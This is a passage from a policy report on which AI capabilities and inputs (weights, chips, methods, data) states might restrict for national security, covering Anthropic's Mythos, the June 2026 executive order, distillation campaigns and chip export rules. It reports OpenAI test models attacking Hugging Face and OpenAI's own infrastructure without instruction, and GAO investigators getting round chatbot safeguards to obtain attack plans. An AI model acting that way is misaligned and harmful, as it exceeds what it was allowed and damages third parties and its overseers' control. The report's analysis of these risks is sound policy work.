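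Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, draws on the history of software security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years had problems, such as teenagers knocking major shopping sites offline. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they oppose "extraordinary" intervention, and they judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause that harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

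The case for resilience has a practical weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. Resilience requires Congress, many agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to do their parts, and the American government has a poor record of organising this. If the hospitals will not be ready, a leaky restriction looks better than it would if the defences were well built.

Some writers treat withholding and resilience as complements. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time to prepare between when a frontier model gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts the preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, a hospital worried about intruders might take an old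 machine off the network, patch it, or make sure it can restore the data from backups.

All of this assumes that there will be time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes that. It expects AI to begin a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years of 2025, and to become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It also argues that they study the wrong users. Hospitals took decades to adopt prediction software, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It considers AI laboratories, governments and armed forces the most important adopters, and a laboratory can use its newest model as soon as it works.

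The figure about doctors is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it. The point about laboratories is much stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of progress in AI methods hardly affects their case, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. But a laboratory that uses its own model for AI research has deployed it, and faces few of the regulations and slow-moving customers that slow AI's adoption elsewhere. Both camps describe the growth as gradual, but they disagree about how steep it will be. If it is steep enough, an adaptation buffer of several months could be too short to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would adopt these measures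 cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Five questions

Each of these works supplies part of a test for deciding what to restrict. Below, this report combines these parts in a way that none of the writers has proposed or endorsed.

1. How grave is the harm? A shift in the military balance would count, and so would mass death or the loss of power and water to a large region. A chatbot's bad financial advice would not, though it may well break the law.
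2. How much does the item add to what adversaries can already get? Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this as "marginal risk". A model that only repeats what is in a public library adds very little, however alarming the subject.
3. Can the state separate it from civilian use? Kapoor and Narayanan recall a 1995 bill that, in its first draft, would have banned sharing bomb-making instructions online. The version that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so it separated the criminal use from the information.
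4. How long can anyone withhold it? This is the length of Toner's buffer. It depends on how fast others can reproduce the item, and on how easily they can steal it.
5. What does restriction cost? The bill includes lost sales, slower adoption, research that doesn't happen, retaliation by other states and the loss of freedom for people who have done nothing wrong.

If the harm isn't grave, or if the item adds nothing, there is no case for a security control, whatever the other answers are. Otherwise the decision depends mostly on whether the time gained justifies the burden of the control. Separability has a large effect on that burden, because restricting a handful of suspicious customers is far less disruptive than taking a model away from everybody. It also helps to ask whether the owner would protect the item anyway, which is Ding and Dafoe's point about externalities. A company has its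 own reasons to guard valuable weights, and the state needs to act only where those reasons aren't enough.

The answers will also change, sometimes quickly. An ability that only one laboratory has in January may be available to anyone by summer. A security control should therefore expire on a set date unless officials can justify it by answering the same questions again. Expiry dates would also help keep the range of controlled technologies from continually expanding.

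### A worked example

Suppose a company's new model is much better than existing tools at finding serious flaws in widely used software. All numbers in this example are invented. Hostile groups will get a similar ability from another source in six months. Defenders who have the model need four months to patch the flaws. Each month that attackers have the ability while the flaws remain unpatched causes $3 billion of damage, and each month that the company withholds the model from the public costs $1 billion in lost civilian use.

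If the company releases the model to everyone at once, attackers have four months before the patches are complete, and the damage is $12 billion. If it gives the model only to defenders for the first four months, the flaws are patched by the time attackers get it. The delay costs $4 billion and prevents $12 billion of damage. The table shows the total cost of several policies, in billions of dollars, and what happens if hostile groups need only one month to catch up.

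| Policy | Rivals match it in six months | Rivals match it in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 12 | 12 |
| Withhold for one month while defenders patch | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold for four months while defenders patch | 4 | 13 |
| Withhold for six months while defenders patch | 6 | 15 |
| Withhold for four months, with patching only after release | 16 | 25 |

The company can waste a delay in two ways. It can withhold the model from defenders too, so that patching starts late and the public pays for both the delay and the attacks. It can also keep withholding the model after the patches are finished. The extra two months in the six-month policy cost $2 billion and achieve nothing unless patching overruns.

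If rivals need only one month, a four-month delay is worse than no delay. Attackers have the ability from the second month whatever the company does, so the last three months of delay only deprive civilian users. A one-month delay is still worthwhile, but it saves just $2 billion. Faster patching would help much more. If defenders could finish in two months instead of four, the total cost with a one-month delay would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion, the same as in the best case where rivals are slow.

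In practice, defenders would presumably fix the worst flaws first, so the first weeks of delay would be more valuable than the later ones. A large software company might finish in days while a small hospital took a year, so an average of four months could obscure who is most at risk. Delay saves money in this example only because a month of attacks costs more than a month without the product. If attacks caused less than $1 billion in damage a month, immediate release would be the cheapest policy in the table.

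The hardest number to know in advance is how long rivals will take to catch up. An official who can't tell whether it will be one month or six could first delay release by one month, which is better than immediate release in both cases. The official could then extend the delay for as long as patching continues and there is no sign that anyone has caught up. This depends on noticing when someone has, which an intelligence agency may be better able to do than the company.

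## Which AI capabilities are security matters?

AI companies already sort their models' abilities by danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. One common element is capability thresholds, the points at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for close tracking of an ability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severity and newness match the first two of the five questions. Those two may be enough for a company deciding what to test for, but a state deciding what to restrict also needs to answer the other three.

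The table gives rough answers for seven kinds of ability as of December 2026.

| Ability | Gravity of harm | Added danger | Separable from civilian use? | How long can anyone withhold it? | Cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | High | High | By customer, but not by skill | Probably months | High if defenders lose it too |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Extreme | Some, mainly for novices | Partly | Uncertain | Moderate, mostly for scientists |
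| Nuclear weapons knowledge | Extreme | Low without nuclear material | Mostly | Long, for what is still secret | Low |
| Automated AI research | Possibly extreme | Possibly high | By where it happens | Unknown | High |
| Military targeting and intelligence analysis | High | Depends on data and weapons | Yes, for finished systems | Varies | Low for finished systems |
| Mass persuasion | Usually gradual | Moderate | Hardly | Hardly at all | High, and it falls on speech |
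| Medicine, teaching, translation | Low | Almost none | Already civilian | Not worth trying | Very high |

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release, on 7 April 2026. Its staff had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found thousands unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's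 servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

"Thousands" is Anthropic's own count. At the time of the announcement, it disclosed details only of flaws that developers had already patched, including these three. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the document has not changed. The count also includes flaws that were found but not yet fixed, and finding a flaw makes people safer only once it is fixed.

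Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. The first recipients were eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added 150 organisations to the project.

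Anthropic had to choose between customers because it could not easily separate the skills needed for defense from those needed for attack. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) to show that it is serious. An attacker also needs to find the flaw and write an exploit. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing that ability would probably make the model worse at both. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access, with fewer blocks on dangerous requests for those who qualified.

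The head start may be short. By June, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) groups it with Mythos as able to find and exploit serious flaws at scale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage.

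The same document gives OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no human attacker. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Restricting customers would not have prevented this.

### The executive order of June 2026

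Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos also led the US administration to speed up its work on AI security. An early draft of an executive order gave officials 90 days to examine new models. President Trump called off a signing in late May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects", and on 2 June signed a version that allowed at most 30 days.

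The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

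Much of the rest of the order concerns fixing vulnerable systems. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These are the sort of defences that advocates of resilience want, and they would be useful even if the NSA set its threshold in the wrong place.

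Mondaq's legal analysis warns that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks harm to its reputation and closer scrutiny. The government also had other ways to apply pressure, and later in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing a few days later. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a review had taken place. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the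 process "productive".

In *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor columnist thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in attack and defence. This reading of the order seems plausible, but it makes the review more an early warning for officials than a safety test.

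Choosing cyber ability was reasonable in June because the evidence was strong and defenders could act on a warning. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at explaining how to make a pathogen would not be covered. A model that was very good at mathematics might not be covered either, even though the NSA said in early December that discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The review also comes just before release, too late to prevent an accident during internal testing.

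Other proposals would cover more risks. Anthropic's, published eight days after the order, cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify dangers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Anthropic's proposals would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer also had over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These size thresholds are easier to check in advance than hacking ability, but they are a cruder guide to danger. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed reviewing open and closed frontier models from any country for cyber, biological and "agentic" risks, such as attempts by models to bypass their safeguards, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's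 Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The public evidence on biological weapons comes largely from companies rating their own models. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a test of how models handle dangerous biological requests, summarises some recent ratings. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, and applied stronger safeguards. It rated the model below its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, although Gemini 3 Pro did reach the alert level beneath it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because the companies' tests are proprietary.

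Anthropic also reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The report is worded cautiously, so it is unclear how many of the scientists, if any, wanted a weapon. But it suggests that harmful biology research is hard to tell apart from legitimate research, even for a company that can see what its customers ask.

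*BioTIER* argues that broad filters block legitimate scientific questions, and that most policies offer a model either to everybody or to nobody. It recommends different levels of access for different risks, so that verified researchers could get help that the public could not. This resembles Anthropic's tiers for security professionals, but a software company can sometimes patch a flaw in days, whereas a vaccine may not exist and takes much longer to develop. A short delay in public access therefore gives less protection against a pathogen than against a hacker, and restrictions on biological help may have to last for years.

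It is hard to measure how much a chatbot adds to what is already public. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), two of them produced plans for bombing crowds and two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid with drones or firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. Investigators had to get around safeguards to obtain some of the details, and they checked the plans with experts and site visits. The GAO called the details "not novel", but said that the chatbots had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and had produced ideas that basic research would not readily have found. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), OpenAI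 replied that the GAO had used an older model and that its safeguards had since improved.

A model that saves an attacker several weeks adds to the danger, but one that supplies expertise the attacker could not otherwise get would add much more. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress seems to rest on a similar judgement. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a bomb in a crowd would fall outside the bill even though it could easily hurt more than 50 people.

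Someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can supply. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists nuclear and radiological dangers as a research area that did not yet meet its criteria for close tracking. States have kept weapon designs secret for decades and civilians have little use for them, so companies can filter out this knowledge with little effort and little loss to users. Filtering matters most against a government that already has the material but lacks the expertise.

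### Automated AI research

Automated AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare, though it does no direct harm itself. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement alongside biology and cyber, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has sections on the same three subjects. Frontier models now write some of their own internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" this kind of development.

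Many firms want an AI system that can write code and run experiments, but most could not use it to build a frontier model, because only a few companies have enough computing power. A state worried about automated AI research would therefore do better to monitor how those few companies use their models internally than to restrict customers' access to this capability. Under the June order, review comes before a model's release, but by then the developer may have been using the model for research for months. Anthropic's draft bill reportedly omits automated research from its list of risks, although the company's June proposals included it.

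### What security practitioners fear

For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work on national security. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They answered more than 70 questions, ranking threats, estimating probabilities and judging policies. Those with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cyber, nuclear, and chemical and biological weapons.

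When asked to pick the top three threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation, 39% flaws in AI systems' own security, and 39% people gradually ceding control to AI. "Misuse by adversaries" describes who causes the harm and could involve almost any ability in the table, so that answer does little to show which abilities concerned respondents. On a more specific question, 52% rated AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws a critical cyber risk, and another 38% rated it high.

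The respondents were also worried about AI that nobody controls. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the answers were not a reaction to that news. When asked what was missing from defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% legal and regulatory frameworks.

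The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, so people already concerned about AI may be over-represented. All respondents were based in the United States, and the researchers did not randomise the order of the answers. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, campaigns on AI and in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The survey is good evidence of what a well-placed group of Americans believes, but much weaker evidence of what the models can do.

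### Targeting, intelligence and persuasion

Military targeting and intelligence analysis are security matters almost by definition, but not all of the technology behind them is. Software that recognises tanks in aerial photographs works much like software that recognises diseased crops. The specifically military parts of a targeting system are mostly the data, the connection to weapons and the knowledge of how a particular army fights. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a joint investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into a reported exchange in which Russia offered combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. If the report is right, China wanted data that it could not easily produce itself. A state can classify such data and the finished targeting system without restricting image recognition in general.

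Intelligence analysis is harder to contain, because a civilian model can do much of it with public information. In the survey, 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources. Restricting that ability would mean restricting the ability to read many documents and draw conclusions, as researchers and journalists do. Governments could more usefully check what their own publications reveal when combined.

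Respondents also wanted limits on the state's own use of AI. Almost all (96%) said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% backed a ban on autonomous military action, and 56% backed a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. In its AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Persuasion fits the five questions less well than the practitioners' worry about it would suggest. The ability to write a misleading article is hard to separate from the ability to write a good one, and controls would affect ordinary political speech. OpenAI's 2025 framework handled persuasion separately, through rules on model behavior and restrictions on political campaigning. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", so the company does not treat the subject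 as trivial.

Some of the evidence is about propaganda getting into models, rather than propaganda they produce. The Digital Forensic Research Lab examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In the year to November 2025, the archive's English-language content from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 pieces to about 40,000. The lab also got an open-weight model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article nearly word for word. This shows that propaganda can end up in a model's weights, but not that the model then changes anyone's mind.

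Fabricated evidence in a crisis is a more plausible security matter. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that generated fake satellite images, and within a day there were fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A government that believed one might retaliate before anyone checked it. But other image generators could probably produce similar pictures, so trustworthy channels for verifying images would help more than requiring a licence to make them.

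Medicine, teaching and translation are mostly not security matters. A bad diagnosis or a mistranslated contract can do serious harm, but ordinary liability and product safety law can deal with it, and better maths tutoring would do little to help a foreign army. Some cases are harder, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions resemble those of someone making a weapon. These cases justify checking some requests and users, but not treating medicine as a whole as a security matter.

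### Grading models by hazard

An unsigned proposal of November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would replace the single cyber threshold with a scale of hazard levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require particular safeguards. The idea comes from the US government's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must handle each pathogen. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

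Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies during model development, with full access to facilities and models. They would look only at national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would undergo the same documented risk assessments and independent tests as new weapons. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

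The proposal clearly improves on the June order because it covers more than hacking and starts before a model is finished. With published levels, a developer would also know in advance what it has to do, which isn't possible with a classified benchmark. But the proposal leaves the agencies the hardest work, which is deciding what each level means. Biosafety levels work partly because a pathogen behaves much the same from one laboratory to the next. A model's abilities can change with the tools it uses and the person asking, so two careful examiners might reasonably put it at different levels.

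The scale also applies to a whole model. Screening biology requests in response to a high biological rating would barely affect translators, but requiring security clearances for every user would put all the model's abilities under security control because of one dangerous ability. A hazard level also measures how much harm a model could do, but not whether adversaries can already get the same help elsewhere. Once an open-weight model offered that help, officials would need to lower the level or explain what the restriction still achieved.

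## Which inputs need guarding: weights, chips, methods or data?

A government can grade a model by its abilities only once there is a model to test. It can act earlier by guarding the chips, methods and data that go into training. It can also guard the weights, which are the product of training but an input for anyone who wants to run or adapt the model. The United States has gone furthest with chips. As of December 2026, it has no export control aimed specifically at weights, though it had one on paper for 22 months.

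### Weights

Training turns data, methods and computing power into one set of numbers, the model's weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all three without understanding any of them. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill a two-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under half an hour. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would not have the people who are building the next one.

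The file's size also helps the defenders. If the developer let only ten gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft would take 200 days. But an attacker might bribe the person who enforces the limit, or walk out with a disk. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. The RAND report set out five security levels. A laboratory at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, one at the third can cope with skilled criminal gangs or disloyal employees, and one at the fifth can withstand a state that has made it a top target.

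No laboratory publishes its level. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing the second level and moving into the third, with a few perhaps attempting parts of the fourth. This guess fits Mahmood's view that no major AI company could keep out a sophisticated state. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt, and the laboratories' security teams want better protection that doesn't slow development.

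That reluctance is a good reason for the state to get involved. When a company decides how much to spend on security, it considers its own losses from a theft, not the harm the thief might do to everyone else. Customers can use a model without holding its weights, so strict protection of the weights need not affect them and would mostly burden the company's researchers.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

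Rivals can acquire a model's abilities without its weights by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but the campaigns were recognisable because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

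The numbers were much larger by September. A later Anthropic report, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot's total was over 23 million, up from 3.4 million in the February report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Defences seem to make a difference. Zhipu first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, but found it too well protected and turned to Opus 4.6.

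The US government has accepted much of this account. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), its main signals intelligence, cyber defence and law enforcement agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

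There is fairly good evidence that distillation is common, but much weaker evidence on how far behind the Chinese models would be without it. The number of exchanges measures only the effort put into distillation. To measure the benefit, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the answers obtained through distillation. Most of the published numbers also come from a company that competes with the accused developers.

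Distillation is hard to stop because it uses the same answers the company sells. The three agencies suggest watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This last measure could be unfair to honest customers who come under suspicion and get worse answers without knowing why. Tom's Hardware adds that some developers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which no check on new customers would catch. So a state can probably slow distillation, but only a ban on selling the model would come close to ending it.

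### The rule that covered weights and chips together

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control both weights and chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau reasoned that the designs and code behind AI models are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Weights are expensive to produce, and training them takes large clusters of advanced chips, so weights and chips were the two inputs that licensing might control.

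The rule put countries into three groups. Companies from 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country got a national allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and a separate route for data centres that accepted tight security.

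The rule created a new category of controlled item, 4E091, for model weights. It covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to the National Law Review. Open-weight models were exempt, and the rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A bank in Brazil could therefore have kept using an American model, but moving the weights to a Brazilian server would generally have required permission.

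Licensing does little to prevent theft because thieves ignore it. The more useful part of the rule was its security requirements for companies storing weights abroad. The fixed threshold would also have let more dangerous models through over time, because better training methods allow developers to reach the same ability with fewer operations.

None of this was ever tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would have stifled American innovation and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The administration called this a rescission, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, because the department had not yet gone through the repeal process.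 The department formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, in a new rule about chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule also removed 4E091.

### Chips

Chips are easier to control than knowledge because each one is a physical object that has to be smuggled, whereas anyone who learns a training technique can pass it on without limit. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of them, along with a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Smuggling therefore does limited damage, at least until China can make enough good chips of its own.

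The American controls had a large gap, however, because companies that couldn't buy chips could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could apparently use these chips remotely without breaking the law, and some may have bought them outright through foreign subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, took the reminder as a sign that American firms had been making such sales illicitly.

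The November rule is meant to close the rental gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. If the data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the law presumes the exporter knew it would serve such companies. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient is American, and separate restrictions apply to the United Arab Emirates.

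The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very few for training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the Diffusion Rule. The new limit therefore applies to many customers who could not be training a frontier model, but might be running finished models or doing smaller experiments. The Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

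One exemption is meant to spare civilian use. Data centres can serve Chinese companies without a licence if the computing is used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, and if the exporter reports it. The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to verify from outside a data centre how the computing is used.

The legal basis is also shaky. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. It now says some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the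 Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Politics probably affected the timing too. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The National Law Review suggests that some of the chips in Southeast Asia went on to China, but also that buyers had little reason to smuggle chips they could rent. If that is right, smuggling may well increase now that renting needs a licence, and the new rule will depend even more on inspectors who can find out where the chips are.

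Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to collect and use millions of answers. It also says the fast progress of Chinese laboratories is not evidence that the controls have failed, since much of that progress came from American models. Both points are reasonable, but if distillation lets a laboratory reach the same result with fewer chips, each chip the controls keep out matters less.

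### Methods

A better training method can substitute for a large number of chips. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for a given result, a laboratory with 50,000 chips can do what previously took 100,000. If one such technique leaked, it might undo much of what export controls achieve.

Many techniques are hard to guard because they can be explained in a conversation. An engineer who changes jobs can't forget that a certain way of ordering the training data worked, or that an expensive experiment failed. Researchers at rival companies are working on the same problems and will often find the same answers. AI models now help them. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and research new model designs, as well as for distillation.

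Some methods are easier to keep secret than others. A complete recipe for a frontier model involves thousands of settings, and much of the skill needed to use it is never written down, so a spy could learn only part of it from one dinner with an engineer. Companies can divide this knowledge so that few employees have all of it. They already have strong commercial reasons to do so, and the state can help by warning them about foreign spies.

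Requiring security clearances for everyone who works on training would be a much bigger step. It might exclude many of the foreign researchers Ball mentioned, and would usually gain a few months of secrecy. That might be worthwhile for a discovery that suddenly made automated AI research far more powerful. For ordinary efficiency improvements, the country would probably lose more from the researchers' departure than it gained from the secrecy.

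### Data

"Data" covers things that have little in common in security terms. Classified military data is the easiest case. Sonar recordings of submarines, or footage showing how an army's drones find their targets, would help a rival build a military system and have little civilian use. The state usually owns such data and already has laws and secure networks to protect it. It needs to extend that protection to any model trained on the data, because the model's weights might reveal some of it.

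Bulk personal data is harder to guard, because private companies hold most of it and trade it for ordinary reasons. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find soldiers, identify spies or blackmail officials, and AI makes the data easier to search and combine. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts deals that would give such data to certain countries, or to people connected with them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

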